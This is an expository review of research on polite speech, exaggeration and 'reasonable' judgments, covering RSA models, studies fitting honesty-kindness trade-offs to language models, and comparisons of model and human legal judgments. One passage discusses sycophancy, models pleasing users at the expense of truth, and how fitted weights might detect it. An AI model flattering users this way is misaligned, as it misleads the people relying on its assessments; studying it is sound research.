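A man shows a friend his new poem, and she says it "wasn't terrible". She may honestly think it is middling, or she may think it is bad and want to spare his feelings. He has to consider her motive as well as her words to infer her opinion. If she never softens her views, he can take the remark at face value, but if she is always kind, she probably liked the poem less than her words suggest.

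*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) extends the RSA model to speakers who want to be kind as well as informative. In its scenarios, someone asks the speaker's opinion of a poem, cake or presentation, which the speaker privately rates from 0 to 3 hearts. The speaker can call it "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", or negate any of these words.

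### How kindness changes what "good" conveys

The model contains two speakers, and the simpler one weighs informing the listener against pleasing him:

S₁(u | s, φ) ∝ exp(α · [φ · ln L₀(s | u) + (1 − φ) · E₀(u) − C(u)])

Here s is the speaker's private rating, and u, L₀, C and α have the same meanings as in the basic model. E₀(u) is the average rating that a literal listener would expect after hearing u, so it is high for "amazing" and low for "terrible". (Yoon and colleagues assume that each extra heart pleases the listener equally.) The mixture parameter φ sets the balance. At φ = 1 the speaker cares only about informing the listener, and at φ = 0 only about pleasing him. The pragmatic listener infers the rating and the balance together:

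L₁(s, φ | u) ∝ S₁(u | s, φ) · P(s) · P(φ)

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the speaker can say only "good" or "bad", neither word has a cost, α is 1, and the four ratings are equally likely beforehand. A literal listener who hears "good" assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.45 to ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 hearts. After "bad", he assigns the same probabilities in reverse order. He therefore expects 2.2 hearts after "good" and 0.8 after "bad".

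For a speaker with φ = 0.5 who thinks the poem deserves 0 hearts, the score for "good" is 0.5 × ln 0.05 + 0.5 × 2.2, which is −0.40, and the score for "bad" is 0.5 × ln 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.8, which is about 0. The exponentials of these scores are 0.67 and 1, so she says "good" with probability 0.67/1.67, or 0.40. The table gives the results for three values of φ, assuming that the listener knows which one applies.

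| Speaker's balance | Chance of saying "good" at 0, 1, 2 and 3 hearts | Rating the listener expects after "good" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only informative (φ = 1) | 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Half and half (φ = 0.5) | 0.40, 0.57, 0.75, 0.86 | 1.8 |
| Only kind (φ = 0) | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 1.5 |

The listener infers a lower opinion from the same "good" when the speaker is trying to be kind. In the last row, the listener learns nothing from the word because the speaker would say it equally often of any poem, so the estimate stays at 1.5, where it was before she spoke.

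Usually the listener doesn't know φ. Suppose he thinks the speaker is equally likely to want only to inform or only to be kind. He expects a rating of 1.5 before she speaks, 1.8 after "good", and 1.0 after "bad". Criticism changes his estimate more than praise does because a kind speaker seldom criticizes. Hearing "bad" also raises the probability he assigns to her wanting only to inform from 0.50 to 0.72.

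Yoon and colleagues describe the same pattern for the full set of phrases. A listener who hears "amazing" can attribute it to the poem's quality or the speaker's kindness, but one who hears "terrible" can be fairly sure that the poem is bad and that the speaker isn't trying to be kind. "Not bad" could come from a kind speaker who thinks the poem is worth 0 or 1 hearts, or from an honest one who would give it 2. Scontras and colleagues explain that the model can infer a speaker's likely opinion from her words and goals, or her likely goals from her words and opinion. *Talking with tact* tested a version of the model with two goals, kindness and honesty, against people's inferences about speakers.

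### Wanting to look both kind and honest

These two goals don't fully explain why anyone says "wasn't terrible". A speaker who wants to inform would do better with "bad", and one who wants to please would do better with "amazing". Yoon and colleagues therefore add a presentational goal, which is to make the listener believe that she has a certain balance of kindness and honesty. Their second speaker reasons about the pragmatic listener:

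S₂(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [ω_inf · ln L₁(s | u) + ω_soc · E₁(u) + ω_pre · ln L₁(φ | u) − C(u)])

E₁(u) is the average rating the pragmatic listener expects after hearing u. The three weights ω sum to 1 and set how much the speaker cares about informing the listener, pleasing him and giving a certain impression. In this formula, φ is the balance the speaker wants to project, which may differ from what she cares about.

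A speaker who wants to look honest gains from using harsh words, since only an honest person would be likely to use them. A speaker who wants to look kind gives even more lavish praise than one who is simply being kind. In the model, speakers prefer indirect phrases such as "wasn't terrible" only when they want to project a mixture of honesty and kindness.

According to an online summary of *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, 202 people chose what to say in 12 scenarios each, with the goal of being informative, being kind or both. For work worth 0 or 1 hearts, people with both goals used more negation than people with only one. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, note that people with both goals preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" even for work worth 0 hearts. Yet in a separate experiment on literal meaning,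 "not terrible" fitted mainly 2 or 3 hearts, and 1 heart to some extent. A speaker who says "wasn't terrible" may therefore think less of the work than the literal meaning suggests.

Yoon and colleagues report that the model with all three goals predicted people's choices better than versions with fewer. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the fitted values and uses them as a human baseline.

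| Participants' goal | Projected balance φ | Presentational weight ω_pre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be informative | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Be kind | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The presentational weight is highest for people whose only goal was to be informative. Since the weights sum to 1, their informational weight can be at most 0.38. It may be safer to read the weights as describing patterns of word choice that do not correspond neatly to the goals the researchers assigned. Read literally, the weights would mean that these people cared more about the impression they made than about the information they gave.

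### "It cost a million dollars" and "some people hated it"

Exaggeration also hides an opinion behind words that are not accurate, but here the speaker expects the listener to notice. Someone who says that her coffee cost a million dollars is complaining about the price. The basic RSA speaker never says anything she knows to be false, so Justine Kao and colleagues changed her goal. As Scontras and colleagues describe it, the speaker may want to convey only one aspect q of the situation, such as the price or her feelings about it:

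S₁(u | s, q) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(q(s) | u) − C(u)])

The expression q(s) stands for the aspect the speaker wants to convey. If she wants to convey her annoyance, she doesn't mind what a literal listener would conclude about the price.

Suppose that 70% of coffees cost $3, almost 30% cost $7 and one in 10,000 costs $1,000,000. Buyers are annoyed 10%, 50% and 100% of the time, respectively. The speaker can name any of the three prices, and she is equally likely to want to convey the price or her feelings. An annoyed speaker who wants to convey her feelings says "a million dollars" with probability 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 0.625, because that price would best convince a literal listener that she is annoyed. A pragmatic listener who hears it concludes that she is annoyed, which had a probability of only 22% beforehand. He gives a probability of 68% to $7, 32% to $3 and about 0.1% to a real price of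 a million dollars. He therefore rejects the stated price, but still expects a higher price than before. (These numbers are invented too.)

Kao and Goodman extended this model to irony, such as "It's terrible out" on a sunny day in California. Their version adds how strongly the speaker feels, so the listener can conclude that she has strong positive feelings about the weather.

A test of exaggeration needs separate questions about what the speaker paid and how they feel. If someone says a coffee cost "a million dollars," a language model can reject the literal price just by knowing what coffee costs, without inferring that the speaker is annoyed. The test should also compare "a million dollars" with a realistic price that is equally surprising, because a high price may suggest annoyance even when the speaker reports it accurately.

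Politeness can also weaken a scalar implicature. "Some people hated your poem" normally suggests that not everyone did, but a kind speaker might say "some" to avoid admitting that everyone hated it. Yoon and colleagues note that listeners readily assume politeness when a remark threatens someone's self-image, so they should be less confident that "some" means "not all". With "Some people loved your poem", politeness instead strengthens the implicature, because a kind speaker would gladly have said "everyone" if it were true.

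Testing only the sentence with "hated" could make a language model seem to account for politeness when it is just reading "some" literally. Many models read "some" more literally after extended reasoning, as the previous section described, and would accept for that reason alone that everyone may have hated the poem. A model that accounts for politeness should infer "not all" more readily from "loved" than from "hated".

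### Fitting the polite speaker to language models

Murthy and colleagues used the polite-speech model to describe how language models choose between honesty and kindness. In a typical item, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt states the expert's true opinion, from 1 to 5 stars, and the language model picks one of the eight phrases for the expert to say. In other versions, the user or the language model is the expert. The researchers also asked the language model yes-or-no questions about whether each phrase matched each star rating, to estimate how it interpreted the phrases. They then inferred the values of α, φ and the three weights that best explained its choices.

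The commercial models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none was newer than April 2025. When given no instructions about goals, they generally projected informativeness more than kindness. Murthy and colleagues then told them to be informative rather than make someone feel good, to do the reverse, or to do both.

Telling the models to be informative raised the informational weight and φ, while telling them to make someone feel good lowered both and raised the presentational weight. When the models were given both goals, φ was more balanced than without instructions. Models from all three companies changed in these directions, and more sharply than people given the same goals. The informational weights varied across goals in a similar way to people's, but the social and presentational weights did not.

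The paper also reports that a small amount of reasoning makes models more informative. Compared with no reasoning, φ was higher by 0.23 with low reasoning effort and by 0.21 with medium effort. However, the comparison with no reasoning was between different models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini. These pairs differ in much more than whether the model reasons first. Low and medium effort used the same models, and φ showed no clear difference between them, although Claude's medium reasoning budget was eight times its low one. The results are therefore weak evidence that reasoning itself makes a model blunter.

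### What a fitted weight shows about a model

The polite-speech model can be fitted to any set of choices, so how much the fitted weights mean depends on how well the model describes those choices. Murthy and colleagues checked this on items they had left out of the fit. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. If they averaged the errors over individual phrases, an error of 0.03 means that the predicted probability of a phrase was typically wrong by about 17 percentage points. Random parameters are an easy baseline to beat. A stronger test would compare the model with a simpler one that lacks the presentational goal, as Yoon and colleagues did for people.

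The weights can also be hard to tell apart. In the example with "good" and "bad", a speaker who wants to please and one who wants to look kind both favour "good". With eight phrases their choices differ more, but both still tend to choose strong praise. Small differences in how often the model chooses each phrase can therefore change which goal gets more weight in the fit.

This matters for the paper's proposal about sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. Murthy and colleagues expected a sycophantic model to have a low φ, a high presentational weight and low informational and social weights. They found this pattern in models instructed to make someone feel good. The pattern does not necessarily show that the models gave more weight to appearing kind than to the listener's feelings, because they were following an explicit instruction to please, and the overlap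 between the social and presentational goals could also explain the low social weight. The researchers suggest testing for the pattern in models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, which would be a better check.

Comparisons with the human values are also rough. The human experiment used ratings from 0 to 3 hearts, while the language models' prompts used 1 to 5 stars. Because each extra heart or star adds one unit of social value, the same weight ω_soc favours praise more strongly on the longer scale. Murthy and colleagues also dropped the original model's small penalty for longer phrases. They acknowledge that the three goals, which suit human speakers, may not be the best for describing language models.

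A fitted weight is still useful for summarizing behaviour, especially for tracking one model through training. Murthy and colleagues did this with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on each of two collections of preferred answers, using DPO in some runs and PPO in others, for a total of eight combinations. The UltraFeedback collection emphasizes truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF emphasizes helpfulness and harmlessness.

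The starting model affected the weights more than the preference dataset did. As expected, UltraFeedback led to higher informational weights and HH-RLHF to higher social weights, but Qwen kept a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama with either dataset. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. With DPO, Qwen's φ rose almost to 1, while PPO brought φ to about 0.7 for all four combinations of model and dataset.

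Murthy and colleagues suggest that a model's original training data may have a lasting influence on its values. Their experiment can't separate that influence from that of later training, because both models had learned to follow instructions before the experiment began. Training also lasted only one pass through each collection, so a longer run might have brought the models closer together.

### Politeness in the models' own words

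People don't usually choose from eight phrases when they are being polite, so Zhao and Hawkins compared the multiple-choice task with free writing. They first gave language models the scenarios from Yoon and colleagues, with the original 0 to 3 hearts, and collected 30 answers to each. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The table shows how closely the models' choices correlated with people's, and how closely the models' choices without a stated goal resembled their choices with each goal.

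| Model | Correlation with people | No goal vs informative | No goal vs kind | No goal vs both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Without a goal, GPT-4o behaved almost exactly as it did when its goal was to be informative, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices were most like those it made with both goals. The smallest model's choices without a goal resembled its choices under every goal, which suggests that the goals had little effect on it. The word "good" can therefore be much stronger evidence of a favorable opinion from one model than from another.

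Llama 3.3 used negation much as people did. When it had both goals, it chose "wasn't terrible" over "was bad" for work worth 0 hearts. But in a given scenario, the models usually gave the same phrase nearly every time, whereas people's answers varied. Giving the speaker different jobs, backgrounds and genders did not make the models' answers more varied. As with thresholds, repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from many people.

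Zhao and Hawkins also found that when the goal was to be informative, models sometimes softened their criticism, while people often chose "was bad". This seems to conflict with Murthy and colleagues' finding that models respond to that goal more strongly than people do. How each study worded the goal may explain the difference. Murthy and colleagues instructed models to be informative "rather than make someone feel good", while Zhao and Hawkins described a speaker who would "not necessarily" make the listener feel good, which still allows the speaker to be kind.

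In the free-writing experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote short replies in the same scenarios, and another 156 people compared them. They preferred the model's reply to the human one 66% of the time, most strongly when the goal was to be informative. They also picked the reply that fitted the stated rating over one written for a different rating 76% of the time when models wrote the replies and 71% when people did. The models' polite replies therefore still reflected the speaker's opinion, at least for readers who already knew that opinion.

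Only 35 of the 1,248 replies (about 3%) used negation the way Yoon and colleagues studied. People and models softened criticism in many other ways; the models, for example, often followed a compliment with a suggestion. A fit to eight phrases may therefore miss most of what a model does when it writes feedback in its own words.

Zhao and Hawkins used the linguistic distinction between positive politeness, which uses compliments and interest to build rapport, and negative politeness, which uses hedging and indirectness to avoid imposing on the listener. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the replies, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. When the work was good, people mostly stopped hedging, but the models continued to hedge.

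Zhao and Hawkins suggest that readers could infer a lower opinion from such hedged praise than the model meant to convey. This follows from the polite-speech model, since a listener who expects plain praise for good work will wonder why the speaker is hedging. But readers who know that a chatbot always hedges should learn to discount it, and the study did not have anyone guess the rating from a reply. The replies that evaluators preferred also used a similar mix of strategies to those they rejected, so the preference for models does not show that hedging is effective. The researchers suspect that evaluators may have picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

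### Recognizing an attitude in someone else's words

Murthy and colleagues and Zhao and Hawkins both gave the language model an opinion and asked it to find polite words. The man with the poem has the opposite task, since he knows the words and has to infer the opinion. A model could be good at one task and poor at the other, for instance writing tactful feedback but taking other people's tact literally. Researchers could use the same scenarios to test this by showing a model only the reply "It wasn't terrible", varying what it is told about the speaker's goals, and asking how many hearts she would give.

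A model that produces or recognizes an evaluation does not necessarily share it. Murthy and colleagues supplied the opinion themselves when they wrote that "you" had tasted a cake and would give it two stars. Similarly, an assistant can correctly report that a reviewer thinks a restaurant is overpriced without having any view about the prices.

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) tested how well students and language models recognise evaluative language in transcripts of TED talks. Annotators decided whether each sentence was evaluative, then labelled the evaluative ones as affect (the speaker's feelings), judgement (of people's character or behaviour) or appreciation (of things and events). Twenty-four linguistics students labelled 22 talks, and three open models (versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large) did the same task. A senior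 researcher's labels for a sample of 440 sentences served as the correct answers.

The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the subjects of the talks. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Label | Students with each other | Students vs senior researcher | Qwen vs senior researcher | Llama vs senior researcher | Mistral vs senior researcher |
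| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluative or not | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Affect | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Judgement | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Appreciation | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did on all three kinds of evaluation. The comparison slightly disadvantages the students, because their agreement figure covers all three annotators and so includes disagreements between the two students. The models still come out ahead after a rough correction for this.

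These results do not establish that models recognize attitudes better than people do. One person supplied the "correct" answers, and neither she nor the students were native speakers of English, though her English was excellent. The students also could not discuss their labels with each other. All the agreement scores are low, and Imamovic and colleagues consider both the human and the model labels too unreliable for training other classifiers.

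Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in interpretation. One student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as appreciation, because the speaker is evaluating a period of time. Another chose judgement, perhaps because the sentence also implies criticism of the people who made the years weird. In other cases, students confused the speaker's attitude with someone else's. When a speaker mentioned people who "didn't really like the music", one student labelled the sentence as affect, although it was the audience who disliked the music, not the speaker.

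The models identified 84% to 90% of the sentences that the senior researcher had labelled as affect, but only 16% to 22% of those she had labelled as judgement, which they often mistook for affect. The prompt encouraged them to be cautious, which may have lowered the figure for judgement. Further training on the senior researcher's labels helped Qwen detect evaluative sentences but did not help it distinguish the three kinds of evaluation.

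Judgement is the category closest to thick words such as "cruel", which people use to describe an act and normally also to condemn it. The low figure suggests that these models often missed moral evaluation or mistook it for an expression of feeling. But the figure covers whole sentences, many of which evaluate someone only indirectly, so the models might do much better on sentences that contain the word "cruel".

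Labels of this kind also can't show whether a model treats the disapproval in "cruel" as part of the word's meaning or as something the listener infers. A more direct test is whether the disapproval can be cancelled. A researcher could ask the model whether a speaker contradicts herself by saying "What he did was cruel, but I don't disapprove of it", and ask the same about "The film was good, in fact excellent". If the model answers yes only for the first, it treats the disapproval as harder to cancel than the scalar implicature from "good" to "not excellent". The question should be about the speaker's consistency, because a model that condemns cruelty might otherwise object to her attitude even if it interpreted her correctly.

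## What models count as reasonable or normal

"Reasonable" is an evaluative word, but people often apply it to quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord gives or how many weeks late a builder finishes. Researchers can therefore ask people and language models for a number and compare the answers. They can test "normal" the same way, and people's use of that word is also partly evaluative.

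### Between the average and the ideal

Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe found in 2017 that people's judgments of how much of something is normal mix the average amount with the ideal one. In a 2020 follow-up, they and other researchers asked people for the first number that came to mind for 40 everyday quantities. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the results. For hours of television a day, people put the average at 3.38 and the ideal at 1.63, and the first number they thought of averaged 2.87.

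This tendency has many exceptions. The first number was on the ideal side of the average for 29 of the 40 quantities. For weekly hours of exercise, it was beyond the ideal, with an average of 4.00, an ideal of 5.58 and a first number of 6.33. For the number of drinks a fraternity member has in a weekend, it was on the opposite side of the average from the ideal. People put the average at 11.12 and the ideal at 6.63, but the first number was 15.64, perhaps because they thought of a stereotype.

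The legal scholar Kevin Tobia predicted in 2018 that "reasonable" would work like "normal". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) reports that he asked more than 200 people about 13 quantities that matter in law, such as how many weeks late a building project runs. As he had predicted, the amounts people called reasonable tended to fall between the amounts they thought average and the amounts they thought ideal. For example, someone who thinks projects usually run eight weeks late, and ideally would finish on time, might call a four-week delay reasonable.

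Tobia's result suggests that a listener needs to know what people would prefer, as well as what usually happens, to estimate the threshold for "reasonable". A model that had learned only how long building delays usually last would therefore tend to set the limit for a reasonable delay too high.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "The speed limit is 45 miles per hour," states the threshold in advance. A standard, such as "Take reasonable care," leaves someone to judge afterwards how much care the situation called for. In an example from Patel and colleagues, the law requires a grocery store to take reasonable care in cleaning up a spill but sets no fixed deadline. Three minutes might be too slow in a crowded aisle and fine in an empty one.

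One could judge the store by how long most stores take, or by how long a store ought to take. Courts have used both standards. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, traces the reasonable person to an English case of 1837, which referred to a man "of ordinary prudence". In 1932, the American judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but held that some precautions are so important that a business can't be excused for omitting them, even if every other business omits them too. Some legal uses of "reasonable" have little to do with ordinary opinion. Patel and colleagues mention the ban on "unreasonable" restraints of trade in American competition law, which isn't meant to follow what the public thinks of a merger or a price agreement.

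A model can misunderstand a standard even when its typical answer is close to people's. If people give a range of answers but the model gives the same number every time, it may be treating the standard as a fixed rule.

### Twenty-five reasonable quantities

Patel and colleagues tested for both problems. They used Tobia's 13 questions and added 12 of their own, covering contracts, accidents, employment, immigration, policing and family life. One is about the reasonable number of hours to leave a 12-year-old home alone, and another is about the reasonable price of a permit to demonstrate in a park.

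The researchers recruited 500 people online. About half gave the reasonable amount for each question and the rest gave the ideal amount, so the main comparison uses the answers of roughly 250 people. The researchers also asked 26 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all released in 2024 or 2025, for the reasonable amounts. Each model answered each question 20 times. The researchers asked both people and models to imagine that they were judging in a legal setting, and told the models to give only a number, without reasoning.

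The ban on reasoning makes the comparison with people fairer, because they didn't deliberate much either. They took an average of 6 minutes and 41 seconds over the whole survey, or at most 16 seconds per question. But the results don't show what a model would say after extended thinking. Some of the models, such as DeepSeek-R1, normally reason before they answer and may have done so despite the ban.

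The researchers removed extreme answers and compared people's "reasonable" amounts with the models' in three ways.

| Test | What it compares | Questions with a significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown–Forsythe | Spread: how far answers lie, on average, from the median of their own group | 20 of 25 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Distribution: the largest gap between the shares of people's and models' answers at or below some number | 23 of 25 |
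| Brunner–Munzel | Direction: whether one group tends to give higher numbers | 19 of 25 |

The third test estimates the probability that a randomly chosen model answer M is higher than a randomly chosen human answer H, with ties counted as half:

p = P(M > H) + ½ · P(M = H)

A p of 0.5 means that neither group tends to give higher numbers. For the number of days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation, the models nearly always allowed more days than the other group (p = 0.94), and the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative shares was 78 percentage points.

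Sixteen questions showed a significant difference on all three tests. Two showed no significant difference on any test: how late a construction project can reasonably be, and how many inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should report them.

Even small differences can be statistically significant in samples this large. The gap between cumulative shares reached 50 points on only four questions: immigrant detention, lawyers' fees, car makers' spending on safety, and non-compete agreements, which stop a former employee from working for competitors. The tests also treat the roughly 500 model answers to each question as independent, although they came from only 26 models. A model that gives the same answer 20 times provides little more evidence than if it had answered once. Some of the smaller differences might not be significant in an analysis that accounted for this.

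The table shows the questions on which Patel and colleagues thought the models favoured the government or companies.

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.66 |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 0.79 |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days | 0.94 |
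| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 0.17 |
| Likelihood that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 0.29 |
| Length of a non-compete agreement | 6 months | 12 months | 0.78 |

The models' answers also allowed police to spend longer tracking a suspect's car by GPS without a warrant than people's answers did, with a median of 2 compared with 1. The question asked for a number of weeks, but the paper reports these medians in days.

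Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well, and that the models' typical answer was not "wildly divergent" on any question. That is fair for most of the 25 questions, but it is hard to reconcile with the answers about detention, where the models' median length was nine times people's.

### How much the answers vary

Patel and colleagues use the median absolute deviation to show how closely the answers cluster. For each group, this is the median of the answers' distances from the group's median. A deviation of 0 means that at least half of the answers were the same number.

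| Reasonable amount | People's deviation | Models' deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a demonstration permit | $75 | $0 |
| Unexpected extra costs in a $10,000 building contract | $500 | $0 |
| Time a 12-year-old can be home alone | 2 hours | 0 hours |
| Share of profits spent on car safety | 5 points | 2 points |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Lawyers' hourly fees charged to a charity | $40 | $50 |
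| Detention of an immigrant | 8 days | 60 days |
| Gap between a used car's odometer reading and its true mileage | 100 miles | 2,000 miles |

The models' answers varied less than people's on 13 of the 22 questions in the published table, equally on four and more on five. At least half of the models' answers for a reasonable permit price were exactly $50. Nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat.

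The models in this comparison come from six companies, so a user who asked several chatbots for a reasonable permit price would often get the same figure and might mistake it for a consensus among people. Training models to follow instructions may be part of the cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that this training narrows the range of answers a model gives when asked for one at a time, even when the model can describe a wider range.

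Patel and colleagues say that on questions such as the landlord's notice, the models treat a standard like a rule. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that their answers are uniform. A model could answer "24 hours" every time and still agree, if asked, that 12 hours would be reasonable in one case and 48 in another. To test this, researchers could name various periods and ask whether each is reasonable, as *MASP* did with the heights of plants. A model that had turned the standard into a rule would accept 24 hours and reject 23, whatever the circumstances. Several US states also set the notice at 24 hours by law, so the models may be right to treat this question as having a rule.

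Asking for a single "reasonable quantity" is also ambiguous, because the phrase can mean the most that would be reasonable or a typical amount within the reasonable range. The wording of some questions hints at one meaning. The detention question is about how long the government "can" detain someone, which suggests a maximum, while the traffic stop question is about how long a "typical" stop should take. If people and models interpreted the questions differently, their numbers would differ even if they agreed about which amounts were reasonable.

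### Favouring the government, or repeating the law

Patel and colleagues describe the models' answers as leaning towards the government and corporations, but cautiously, since they did not design the questions to detect such a lean. Another explanation is that the models reproduce figures from laws, contracts or legal guides, while most people don't know these figures and answer from their sense of fairness.

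The median answer to the detention question, 90 days, fits this explanation well. US immigration law gives the government a 90-day "removal period" to deport someone after a final removal order. But the models did not all repeat that figure, because their answers were less tightly clustered than on the landlord's notice, and about half were either 30 days or fewer or 150 or more. Some models may have picked up another legal figure, such as the six months of detention after a removal order that the Supreme Court treated as presumptively reasonable in 2001. The breakdown of answers by model would show whether they cluster at 90 and 180 days.

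Removing extreme answers does not explain the gap. The published sample sizes suggest that the researchers dropped about 28 of some 247 human answers on detention. Even if all 28 were very long periods, restoring them would probably leave the human median far below 90 days.

Other questions are harder to explain in this way. Since 2012, the Supreme Court has treated attaching a GPS tracker to a car as a search, which normally requires a warrant. A model that repeated the law would therefore allow no warrantless tracking, yet the models' median was above zero and above people's. No law sets the share of profits a car maker should spend on extra safety features. The models' answers to that question may reflect what companies typically spend, or a lower standard for companies than people apply. The pollution question is about how likely something is to happen, so answering it is closer to forecasting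 than to judging what is reasonable.

The models also didn't consistently favour governments and corporations. They set a lower price for a demonstration permit than people did, which favours protesters over the city. They accepted smaller cost overruns from builders and fewer data breaches from technology companies than people did. All three differences were significant.

Lawyers' fees are a useful comparison because a high fee for a charity's legal work benefits neither the government nor the charity. The models' answers exceeded people's about as often as they did on detention (p = 0.94 in both cases). This is probably because lawyers charge more than most people suppose, and models trained on a lot of text about lawyers have learned their usual rates.

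I think that knowledge of laws and prices explains a good part of the differences, including the largest, and that the case for a political lean rests mainly on a few questions, such as car safety. Both explanations can be true of the same answer. Governments write the laws, and companies write most non-compete agreements, so a model that learned what is reasonable from those documents would often give answers that favour their authors. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could tell the model that the case arose in a country with a 30-day removal period. A model that was repeating the law should switch to 30 days, while a model that favoured the government should still allow more time than people given the same information.

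Repeating the law also may not be a mistake here, because the instructions specified a "legally reasonable" amount. Someone would need the legal figure to know whether a detention is lawful, and the human figure to know what a jury would find reasonable.

### Whose judgments the models resemble

Scholars have long worried that people use "reasonable" to present one group's outlook as everyone's. Patel and colleagues therefore checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of some groups than others. They treated each set of answers as a list of 25 numbers, rescaled so that dollars and days counted equally. They then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists rise and fall together across the questions.

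| Groups compared | Average similarity to the models | Difference, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men / women | 0.702 / 0.695 | 0.10 |
| White / non-white | 0.702 / 0.686 | 0.22 |
| Aged 45 or over / under 45 | 0.706 / 0.691 | 0.20 |
| Bachelor's degree or more / less education | 0.706 / 0.687 | 0.25 |

All four differences are statistically significant, and every model family showed the same pattern, but the differences are small. A randomly chosen set of answers from the more educated group is closer to the models than one from the less educated group about 57% of the time. For men and women, the figure is about 53%.

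The significance tests make these differences look more certain than they are. The researchers compared artificial lists rather than real people's, building each one by drawing an answer to each question separately from a group's pool of answers. The published statistics imply about 10,000 of these lists per group, although only about 250 people had given "reasonable" amounts, and about a quarter of those were not white. With enough artificial lists, any difference between two pools becomes significant, even one that arose by chance from who took part.

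The researchers compared the human groups on each question separately and found clear differences on only three. Graduates gave higher figures for lawyers' fees, and men gave higher figures for interest rates and permit prices. Every model family was closer to graduates on lawyers' fees, and four of the six were closer to men on interest rates. Graduates may know more about what lawyers charge, in which case the similarity on that question comes more from shared information than from a shared outlook.

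### Which factors matter, and how much

A question that asks only for a reasonable number of weeks gives a model almost nothing to reason about, so Arbel tested whether models respond to the same features of a case as people do. Asking a model about a famous case would not show this, because the judgment may be in its training data. Showing a model two versions of a case side by side would not work well either, because the comparison can reveal which difference the researcher is interested in, and the model can adjust its answers to match.

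Arbel's solution is to simulate a randomized trial. The researcher writes two versions of a scenario that differ in one feature, randomly assigns one version to each session with a model, and compares the average judgments. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the model can't make its answers consistent across the two versions. Arbel used this method to repeat three published experiments on people, with about 10,000 simulated judgments in all.

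In the first, which was about negligence, both the models and the people in the original experiment gave more weight to whether others usually take a precaution than to whether it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Law textbooks often present reasonable care as a matter of such costs and benefits. Under Learned Hand's formula, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the potential loss multiplied by its probability. For example, it would be negligent to skip a $100 repair that removes a 1% chance of $20,000 in damage, because the expected loss is $200.

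In the second experiment, people thought that a lie about what a transaction essentially is undermines consent more than a lie about another fact that matters to the person deceived, even when they judged that fact more important. People would therefore tend to say that a car buyer had consented if the seller lied about the car's accident history, which may be what the buyer cares about most, but not if the seller said the contract was only a receipt. The models reproduced this pattern. In the third experiment, both the models and people judged fees hidden in a contract to be more enforceable than fair, and the models' answers were closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of legal professionals.

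These are better tests of whether a model has learned how people judge than the bare questions are, because two of the three results contradict what legal textbooks teach. A model could still recall the original study from its training data, since starting each session afresh only prevents it from comparing the two versions. A replication is therefore more convincing the more its scenarios differ from the published ones.

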